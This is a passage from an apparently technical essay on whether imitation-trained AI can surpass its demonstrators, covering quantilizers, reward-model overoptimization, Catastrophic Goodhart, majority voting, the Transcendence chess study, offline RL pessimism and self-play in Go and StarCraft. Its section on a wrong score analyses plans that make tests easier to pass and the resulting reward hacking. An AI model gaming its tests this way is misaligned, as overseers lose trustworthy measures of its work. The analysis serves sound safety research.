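Departures from the reference compound over a long project. If the AI makes 100 decisions and picks from the top tenth of options each time, each choice can be ten times as likely as under the reference. The full sequence of choices can then be 10<sup>100</sup> times as likely, and the KL divergences add up to 230 nats.

This matters only for some kinds of harm. Suppose a disaster takes a single bad act, which the staff would commit in at most one in 100 million decisions in any situation. The AI would then commit it in at most one in 10 million decisions, or about one in 100,000 projects. But suppose a disaster takes twenty particular acts in a row, each of which the staff would choose one time in ten. The staff would complete the series once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If each act made up the top-scoring tenth of the options, the AI would complete the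 series every time.

Selecting at each decision also increases the gain. Suppose every decision adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the project's quality, with a standard deviation of one point. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of *complete projects* gains 17.5 points on average and keeps its factor-of-ten bound. If it picks from the top tenth at *each decision* instead, it gains 175 points on average. Designers would have to generate about 10<sup>68</sup> complete projects to gain that much by choosing among them, whereas step-by-step selection needs only about ten candidates per decision.

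This is a serious problem for premise 2 of the cap argument, which says that superhuman results need acts that are unlikely under the reference. The sequence as a whole is extremely unlikely, but no single step is, and the AI can find the sequence with little computation. In practice the gain would be smaller, because decisions interact and because the AI needs a score that identifies at each step which option will help in the end. Exceeding the demonstrators this way also gives up the bound on harms that take many steps. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

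The same multiplication occurs when one quantilizer's output becomes the reference for the next. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a forum post that proposes such a scheme, acknowledges that "iteration increases risk arbitrarily." Three rounds that each keep the top tenth can multiply the risk by up to 1,000. The post suggests that each round might also get better at detecting catastrophes, so the total risk could be negligible, but it gives no argument that the risk added by each round would fall fast enough.

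### When there is almost nothing to choose between

Wei Dai asked where a quantilizer's reference distribution would come from, since a very good model of one person leaves the quantilizer almost no choice. Suppose such a model gives Ana's next action a probability of 99.9 percent, and every alternative scores higher. A quantilizer that keeps the top-scoring tenth of the probability makes those alternatives ten times as likely, which raises their total probability to only 1 percent, so 99 percent of the time it still does what Ana would have done.

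A worse model would leave more options to choose from, but Dai pointed out that the extra options would reflect the model's mistakes more than anything about the person. He considered having the person randomize her choices on purpose, but he was unsure how she should do that.

One reply was that a person passes over many plans she could have followed, often because they didn't occur to her rather than because she judged them bad. Designers could therefore predict what she would do under small changes, for example if she saw her options in a different order, felt slightly warmer or had just thought of some random word. The reply included the caveat that some changes can lead to worse decisions, as when the model changes the temperature for someone deciding whether to wear a jacket.

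A model of many people would give the AI a wider range of behavior to choose from, but it would make the whole group the demonstrator. The guarantee would then be that the AI won't take any action much more often than somebody in the group would, and the group may include people the laboratory would not have hired.

### When the score is wrong

The gains described so far depend on a score that measures quality perfectly. Suppose instead that the AI scores plans by the number of tests passed, and that one plan in 1,000 makes the tests easier to pass. Such a plan scores higher than any plan that leaves the tests alone, but its real quality is only average.

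| Fraction kept (q) | Kept plans that loosen the pass mark | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Real quality, again in standard deviations above the staff's mean, is highest when the quantilizer keeps roughly the top hundredth. With a smaller q, dishonest plans make up a growing share of the kept fraction. At q = 0.002 they make up half of it and average real quality falls to about 1.7, and at q = 0.001 the whole gain disappears. The bound on harm still holds in every row, but in the last row the laboratory has accepted up to 1,000 times the risk for no benefit.

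Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from these labels. The researchers then optimized answers against the smaller models and watched what happened to the gold score. For best-of-n it followed the formula

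$$d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where α and β are constants (this β is not the reference distribution) that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. By d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak, it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the divergence alone doesn't show how hard a method has optimized.

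Random error in the score can't explain such a fall by itself. If the error is normally distributed, independent of quality and just as variable, keeping the top tenth raises average real quality by 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 without error, but stricter selection still helps. A fall requires errors that are more extreme or related to quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, an agent can reach any average score without actually doing better than the reference, even if its KL divergence from the reference must stay below an arbitrarily small limit. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of one exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t², so that errors above a million points occur once in a trillion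 actions. An agent that takes such an action once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least ten points with hardly any real improvement, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.00015 nats.

A quantilizer can't exploit the error as easily, because it has to keep a whole fraction of the distribution. But Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above some threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average real quality of the chosen actions falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality but has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, the average real quality keeps rising.

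The researchers tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Including the best example in 1 percent of answers would have added more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

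Errors in the score can also do more harm when coverage is poor. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure coverage by taking a better policy's answers and averaging how many times as likely each one is under that policy as under the reference. Call this average C, so a large C means poor coverage, and let ε be the score's typical error on the reference's own answers. They prove that for any selection method there are problems where it falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√C·ε. With an ε of 0.01, this minimum shortfall is 0.025 if C is 100 and 0.25 if C is 10,000. Selecting well among answers the reference rarely gives therefore requires a much more accurate score.

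With best-of-n, drawing more candidates makes the method less likely to miss a good answer, but the damage from scoring errors can grow in proportion to √n·ε, where n is the number of candidates and ε is the size of the error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this term is 0.1 for 100 candidates. For 10,000 it is 1, the whole scale, so the guarantee is worthless. Huang and colleagues propose giving each answer a chance proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, instead of always taking the top one. The guarantee for this method doesn't weaken as candidates are added.

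They tried both methods with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates for each question. On school mathematics problems with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with taking a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method by 12.4 percent. The new method prevented the loss of accuracy in this test, but most of the gain came from using a better reward model.

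Better scores require more data, and this too has diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues study a score learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their model, the gain grows at most in proportion to the square root of either ln M or the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Each additional nat of useful divergence therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates for each prompt, and the best gain at each data size closely followed √(ln M). For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit almost as well. Under either fit, ten times as much feedback brings less than ten times the improvement.

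Two papers study the worst cases. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of error, however small, some proxy with that much error leads to catastrophe when an agent optimizes it. The paper notes that the proxy in its proof is unnatural, and that the theorem does not show how often training would produce one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a very capable agent with a fixed, flawed objective tends to cause catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. They also find that constraining the agent's abilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and leads to valuable outcomes. This supports the idea behind quantilizers, but designers would still have to find the right amount.

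### What quantilizers have done in practice

The bound on harm assumes that unscored effects can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when they can also be good. Suppose one plan in a thousand accidentally saves many lives, another in a thousand accidentally kills as many people, and the score registers neither effect. The staff's plans then do no harm on average, but a quantilizer might discard the first plan and keep the second, however many lives are involved. Carey proves that if unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimization, depending on the details.

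Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a misleading score. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball used the game's own score, which players can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this trick as a failure. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

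In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the misleading score and did worse than the quantilizers. In Hopper, a quantilizer that kept the top hundredth of the demonstrations also did much better than an imitator of all of them, but quantilizers that kept more did only slightly better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, even though Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

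One likely reason is a shortage of demonstrations. Carey's quantilizers learned from recorded attempts and had no access to the full distribution those attempts came from. There were 3,835 recordings for Hopper but only 380 for Video Pinball, so the top 1% of the pinball recordings was about four games.

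## Averaging out mistakes and recombining skills

Best-of-n and quantilizers use a score to choose, and errors in that score can eliminate the gain. Majority voting works without a score. If three independent judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, all three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time, and with 101 it is almost never wrong.

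The gain disappears if the judges share their errors. If three people learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same 30 percent of questions wrong, they are right 70 percent of the time however they vote. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent judges are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 35.2 percent of the time. But when voting helps, the majority is more accurate than any single judge, even though every answer it gives is one that at least one judge gave.

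### Why plain copying doesn't count votes

A model trained on many people's work doesn't automatically get this benefit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k demonstrators, each equally likely to supply the recorded action in any situation. With unlimited data, the best predictor of the records is the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. A policy's expected score R is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so for the learned policy f̂ and the demonstrators f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>k</sub>,

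$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

On a single decision, a model that samples from what it has learned can't do better on average than the best demonstrator, because its expected performance is an average of the demonstrators' performance. This is the strictest form of the argument that imitation caps a model at its demonstrators' level.

Changing how the model samples gets around this. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, written τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 a split of 70 to 30 becomes 84 to 16, and near zero the model almost always takes the most likely action. Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

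Here is how two people who are usually wrong can produce a model that is always right. Only the first of three protocols works:

| | First protocol (works) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Ben | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Plain sampling from the average succeeds 40 percent of the time, the same rate as Ana and Ben. At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the first protocol. A low-temperature copy of Ana alone would always fail, because her most common choice is wrong.

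A copy can outperform even a single demonstrator if her errors are random. If Ana knows the right protocol but slips three times in ten, a copy that always does what she most often does will never slip. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature always helps in a case like this, and when each demonstrator is an expert in one area and guesses at random elsewhere.

Always taking the most common action departs only slightly from the reference on each decision. If that action has a probability of 70 percent, always taking it makes it 1.4 times as likely and puts the model 0.36 nats from the reference. The model never takes a rarer action, including any one-in-a-million catastrophe, so for a single act this is safer than a quantilizer. The danger comes from always doing what the staff usually do. If they skip a safety check six times in ten, the model will always skip it. If they inspect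 one culture in ten for contamination, chosen at random, the model will never inspect any.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on games from the chess site Lichess, which had about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves. They were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

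At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points stronger than the best players it learned from, and should score about 95 percent against them. Neither model showed this gain at normal temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. These results fit the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but sometimes blunder, each in a different way, so their blunders cancel out.

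The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, 2000-rated players would differ from 1500-rated ones by knowing things that hardly any of the demonstrators know, and a vote among the demonstrators can't supply that knowledge. As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the data with higher cutoffs. The measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique, and there were only three models. But the explanation fits the arithmetic of voting, and it implies that averaging raises a group to the level of its shared knowledge but no higher.

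The researchers themselves caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### When demonstrators know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources. *Denoising* is the voting effect. *Selection* means answering each question as the people who know about it would. *Generalization* means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

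They tested all three with a large web of facts about fictional people, places and things, which no model could have seen before. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs about them, and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at zero temperature, where it always picks its most likely answer, but stayed close to the experts' level at normal temperature. Picking the most likely answer works like a vote, which can be right even when each expert is usually wrong, because about twenty experts give the same right answer to each question while the other eighty are split among many wrong ones.

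In practice, people often make the same errors. Suppose nine of the laboratory's ten staff believe that an old freezer still reaches −80 °C, and only the technician who services it knows that it doesn't. The staff would vote nine to one for the mistake. But if each of the nine mentions the freezer once and the technician logs its temperature fifty times, correct records outnumber wrong ones fifty to nine. This is selection, and it works because people write more about what they know. In the experiment, a model trained on experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts could still reach near-perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

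Selection also falls outside the proof that plain sampling can't beat the best demonstrator, because that proof assumes every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the action in every situation. Two writers who are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's would both score 50 percent on a test split evenly between the subjects. If each writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text exactly scores 90 percent with plain sampling.

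Learning from many people can also make a model's answers worse. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) points out that on some subjects the least knowledgeable people write the most. A model trained to predict text will answer questions about water as a hydrologist would, but it will answer questions about astrology as an astrologer would.

Generalization was the hardest of the three. In the laboratory example, Ana might know which company makes an antibody and Ben might know which country that company is in, while nobody knows both. Abreu and colleagues tested a model with a billion parameters on such questions. It could recall nearly all the single facts, but after training on 80,000 examples of two-step facts that individual experts knew, it answered only 34 percent of the new combinations correctly. Guessing based on which words tend to occur together would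 have scored 20 percent. Rewording the single facts in more ways raised the score to 37 percent.

Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised accuracy to over 60 percent. Once it has written the company's name, each remaining step is one that some expert could have done, so the problem is again one of selection. By taking many short steps, each within some expert's knowledge, the model can therefore reach an answer that no expert could have given.

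Cunningham distinguishes beating the average person, beating the person who is best overall, and beating whoever is best on each question. Reducing noise and combining specialists can achieve the first two. The third requires something more, such as inferring an answer from several people's knowledge or using different assumptions about patterns in the world than people do. When he wrote, Cunningham had found no clear case of a language model achieving the third, but the two-step questions are a small, artificial example.

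### Joining the best parts of different routes

Voting and selection work one decision at a time. Over a long task, a system can also join the good part of one demonstration to the good part of another. *Offline reinforcement learning* does this using a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards, without trying out new actions during training.

Take two couriers who drive samples from the laboratory to a hospital, both by way of the market square:

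| | Laboratory to square | Square to hospital | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | River road, 10 minutes | High street, 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Eli | Ring road, 25 minutes | Back lane, 10 minutes | 35 minutes |

The fastest route is the river road and then the back lane, which takes 20 minutes, but neither courier has ever driven it. Copying the fastest recorded trip, Eli's, takes 35 minutes. An offline learner instead works backward from the hospital. The fastest recorded way from the square to the hospital takes 10 minutes, so the learner records the square as 10 minutes away. It then calculates that the full trip from the laboratory takes 10 + 10 = 20 minutes by the river road and 25 + 10 = 35 minutes by the ring road. It therefore chooses the river road and then the back lane.

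*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *trajectory stitching* and explains why some imitators are bad at it. The Decision Transformer, a model that predicts actions from a target score, learns from whole recorded sequences. If none of them contains the full combination, the model may not produce it reliably.

How far the 20-minute route departs from the demonstrators depends on what information the reference uses. If it uses only the van's current location, each road has a probability of one half, so the new route has a probability of one quarter and always taking it gives a divergence of 1.4 nats. If the reference also uses the road the van came by, the new route has a probability of zero and the divergence is infinite, because no demonstrator who took the river road then took the lane.

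This also matters for safety. Ana might clean her bench with bleach and Ben might clean his with acid, and both might have done so for years without harm. An agent that starts cleaning Ana's way and finishes Ben's way releases chlorine gas, even though somebody in the laboratory takes each of those actions every day. The combination would look familiar if the description of the situation left out that the bench is wet with bleach, whereas including that detail would show that nobody has ever applied acid to a bench in that state.

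### Pessimism about thin records

When an AI learns from a fixed record, the action with the best average result may be one that somebody tried once and got lucky with. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that choosing the action with the best recorded average can go badly wrong, even when the demonstrators take the best action nine times in ten.

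Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each action's average reward, and to make the penalty larger the fewer times the action appears. For rewards between 0 and 1, the method picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where r̂(a) is the action's average reward in the records, N(a) is the number of times it appears, A is the number of possible actions and δ is a small allowance for error. With ten possible protocols and δ = 0.05, three of them might look like this:

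| Protocol | Times used | Success in the records | Penalty | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 900 | 50% | 6 points | 44% |
| Occasional | 25 | 80% | 35 points | 45% |
| Tried once | 1 | 100% | 173 points | below zero |

The method ignores the lucky single success, but it does leave the usual protocol for the occasional one.

The guarantee holds relative to any policy that the records cover, including the best one, whatever the average demonstrator does. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number C, the largest ratio between how often a policy takes some action in some situation and how often the records contain that action there. For a single decision, the method's expected reward falls short of a covered policy's by at most about √(C/N), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of records. With 100,000 records and the same ten protocols, the method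 will, with 90 percent confidence, come within 5 percentage points of an action that makes up a tenth of the records. If the action makes up only a thousandth of them, the guaranteed margin widens to 49 points.

The coverage number C can stay the same as a route gets longer, even though the chance of finding the whole route at random shrinks exponentially. In the courier example C is 2, because the best route uses each of its two roads twice as often as the couriers do. With a hundred junctions in a row and two couriers who each know the best road at half of them, C is still 2, as long as both pass through every junction. A driver who chose between their roads at random would find the best route about once in 10<sup>30</sup> trips. The guarantee still requires more records for longer tasks, and in Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound the number grows with the fifth power of the length. For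 a hundred steps that factor is 10<sup>10</sup>, which is large but far smaller than 10<sup>30</sup>.

The same calculation applies to the laboratory's three staff, whose best combined policy would succeed 73 percent of the time. The step with the least coverage is Chen's analysis after good cells and a good test. The combined policy reaches that step in 81 percent of projects, but that step occurs in only 12 percent of recorded projects if all three staff do equally many. So C is about 7, and the records cover the combined policy well, even though it would succeed more than twice as often as Chen does. This assumes that good cells are equally good whoever grew them.

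*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. The method works backward from the last step, as in the courier example, and subtracts a penalty from the estimates at each step. If the penalties are large enough to bound the errors in the estimates, the result falls short of the best path by at most twice the sum of the penalties along that path. If the best route uses the river road and the lane, with penalties of one and two minutes, the chosen route takes at most six minutes longer. Having few records of other roads does not raise that limit. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for an important class of problems, no method can do much better with the same records.

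Where coverage is good, these results refute most of the cap argument. But they are guarantees about the score, not about safety. A policy that switches from the usual protocol to the occasional one uses the occasional one 37 times as often as the staff did. Twenty-five uses without an accident show only, with 95 percent confidence, that accidents happen less than about 11 percent of the time. And if the score doesn't register accidents, the penalty does nothing to prevent them. Jin and colleagues explicitly place no limit on how far the learned policy may move from the demonstrators. Their method keeps the policy close to the evidence, and there can be plenty of evidence for an action that is far from what people usually do.

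### Falling back on the demonstrator

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a more conservative design, in which the agent copies the demonstrator's probability for any action that appears fewer than a chosen number of times in a given situation. The agent can improve on the demonstrator only by changing how often it picks the better-documented actions.

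For example, the staff might grow cells at 37 degrees 60 percent of the time, at 35 degrees 30 percent and at 33 degrees 10 percent, with only three recorded attempts at 33. The agent would keep 33 degrees at 10 percent and move the other 90 percent to 37 or 35 degrees, whichever works better. It never makes a poorly understood action more likely in a given situation than it was for the staff. If 35 degrees works better, the agent departs from the staff's behavior by 0.99 nats, all of it toward something the staff have done many times.

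Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the demonstrator's. The permitted loss shrinks as the threshold rises, and further if the records suggest a large improvement. One of their test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. At 95 percent confidence, getting the permitted loss down to a tenth of the largest possible return, before counting any suggested improvement, would take a threshold of about 33 million records for each move in each square. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up, used a threshold of ten in its experiments.

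So the theorem explains why the method should work but guarantees almost nothing at the sizes people use. In 100,000 repeated experimental runs, though, the method was safer than its competitors and did better on average. The proof doesn't cover a variant that can also make poorly documented actions less likely, but Laroche and colleagues found it even safer in practice.

### When recombining beats copying

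*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong et al., 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with plain imitation. If the records come from a perfect expert and nothing is known about the task's structure, neither method can do better than the other in the worst case. There is nothing to recombine, and neither method learns what to do in situations the expert never met.

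Offline learning has an advantage over imitation when only a few moments in a task matter. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths, but it has to go through the doorway correctly. Rewards let the learner quickly discover that most of its choices in the room are fine, while an imitator keeps trying to reproduce the expert's exact movements. The advantage also grows when tasks are long and the data is imperfect. Under certain coverage conditions, the loss grows with the square root of the task's length for offline learning, but in proportion to the length for imitation.

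The most surprising result is that worse demonstrations can produce better agents. Kumar and colleagues gave offline learning a set of noisy demonstrations, which included failed attempts, and gave imitation an equal amount of expert data. On three robot-arm tasks the success rates were:

| Task | Imitating experts | Offline learning from noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 85.7% |
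| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 90.3% |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 92.4% |

On the first task, offline learning from the *expert* data reached only 23.5 percent, so including mistakes in the data helped a great deal. Mistakes show what happens off the expert's path and how to get back, and a model that only copies the expert lacks that information when its small errors start to grow.

Offline learning doesn't always beat imitation. Without careful tuning, it did no better than imitation on most of the expert data. Even after tuning, it scored 79.1 percent on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, while imitation scored 86.3. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imitation alone performs about as well as many popular offline methods if the model can represent several ways of doing the same thing. Part of offline learning's reputation may therefore come from comparisons with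 imitation models that were too simple.

Recent work on robots shows how much recombination can add in physical tasks. *NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) starts from demonstrations of folding laundry in which one person might fold the sleeves well and fumble the bottom, while another does the reverse. The system looks for places where switching from one recording to another would shorten the job or rescue a failed attempt. One model proposes a short series of movements to connect the two recordings, and a second predicts whether those movements would end in the right place. The system adds the connections that pass this check to the full set of original demonstrations, then trains an ordinary imitator on the combined data.

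In 50 trials per task on a real robot, this raised the success rate by 24 percentage points for folding sweaters and 18 points for racking dishes, compared with the strongest alternative on each task. The connecting movements are new, but they take the robot away from its demonstrations only briefly, to reach a situation already in the recordings. Because the check on each connection is a learned prediction, it is good evidence that the movement will work but weaker evidence that it will do no damage on the way.

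### Steps nobody has demonstrated

None of these methods works for steps that never appear in the data. If no courier has ever crossed a certain bridge between the laboratory and the hospital, the records can't show whether it would save fifteen minutes or collapse. C is infinite for any route that uses the bridge. Jin and colleagues call this *intrinsic uncertainty* and prove that no analysis can remove it. Abreu and colleagues likewise say that their three categories leave out the discovery of new skills.

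How much this rules out depends on what counts as a step. Recombination could in principle reach a result like the quasi-Riemann proof, though the right combination would still have to be found. The laboratory's unused instrument is different because nobody knows what pressing its buttons does to the cells, even though the buttons themselves are familiar.

Some researchers regard the limit as a defect to fix. *ASTRO* (2025), another method for joining recorded routes, criticizes earlier ones for choosing only destinations that the demonstrators' own behavior would reach, which limits the possible improvement. It generates routes outside that range and checks them with a learned model of the world. The further a route goes from the records, the more its safety depends on the model's predictions about situations missing from its training data.

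Competitive Pokémon gives a rough idea of how well a system can learn to play from human records alone. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) reconstructed more than 475,000 human battles, then trained models of up to 200 million parameters on them. The training gave more weight to moves that led to better results than expected. In online play against people, the largest of these models had an estimated 41 to 58 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. The best human players have a 74 to 90 percent chance.

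So recombining a decade of human play produced agents roughly as good as the average member of a fairly expert community, even though the records included players of every level. When the researchers added battles between their models, played with deliberately unrealistic teams, the figure rose to between 64 and 80 percent and the agents entered the top 10 percent of active players. Some of that gain may come from having more data, but the extra data came from the models' own play.

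## Practice beyond the demonstrations: evidence from games and driving

The Pokémon agents improved when their developers added battles the models had played against each other. In *self-play*, an agent practices against copies of itself, which produces situations and results that no human record contains. Games are well suited to measuring what self-play adds, because developers have trained game-playing agents with human data, without it, and with a penalty for departing from it.

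### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The network predicted the human player's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of the network through self-play, rewarding it only for winning. The copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original network.

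Their full program, AlphaGo, still used the imitator to suggest moves. AlphaGo looked ahead by simulating possible continuations. At each step it followed the move with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)},$$

where P(a) is the imitator's probability for move a and N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search worked better with the imitator's suggestions than with those of the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

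With this bonus, the search starts from human habits but can depart from them. Suppose people play one move half the time, and the search has already tried it 50,000 times. That move's bonus has shrunk to 0.00001. An untried move that people play once in 10,000 times has a bonus ten times as large, so the search will try it unless its estimated value is clearly lower.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that always played such a move would be 9.2 nats from human players on that turn alone, and a quantilizer that kept the top tenth of human moves would play it at most one time in a thousand.

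AlphaGo's move 37 was rare, but the human record covered it. Google put the odds of a human playing it at one in 10,000, the same odds it gives for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Ten thousand draws from an accurate model of human play would have a 63 percent chance of including a move this rare. Move 37 seems to support the cap argument's premise that superhuman results need unlikely acts, but recognizing that the move was good was harder than generating it, and AlphaGo's ability to judge positions came from self-play.

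In 2017 the team dropped human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems trained on it. They gave their new program, AlphaGo Zero, only the rules, and it started with random moves. It ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move, then trained its network to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The better network improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

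The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better than the self-taught network at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 percent right compared with 49.0 percent, but the self-taught player became stronger at Go within 24 hours of training.

The self-taught network's first choice still matched the professional's move about half the time, although it was never trained on human games. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later came to favor variations that nobody had known. A larger network trained for 40 days was much stronger and matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3 percent. So a program can far surpass people while playing many of the same moves.

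These results show a ceiling on pure imitation, but not on programs that start from human games and then practice. AlphaGo Master, which did both, beat top professionals 60–0 online. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days without human games beat Master by 89 games to 11, but Master also used hand-designed inputs, so its human games may not explain the gap.

Self-play has since produced superhuman players of several other games without human data, including chess and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. People have also learned from these programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and taught them to four chess grandmasters using example positions. All four then did better on test positions than before. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can adopt some of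 the ways a program departs from human play. An AI later trained to imitate those people could then learn them too.

### Human play as a guide to learning

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaStar, which learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from human play. It outranked 99.8 percent of officially ranked players. Agents trained without human data were much weaker.

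So AlphaStar far surpassed its average demonstrator with the penalty in place, and human data helped it do so. Random actions in StarCraft almost never produce a working strategy, so an agent that starts without human data has few successes to learn from. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that developers have typically used such penalties to help agents explore and learn from less experience.

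*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound on how much practice an agent needs to get within a given distance of the best policy when it is penalized for departing from a model of its demonstrators. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth. But the proof assumes that the demonstrators are close to the best possible, so it doesn't show that the penalty is harmless when they are mediocre.

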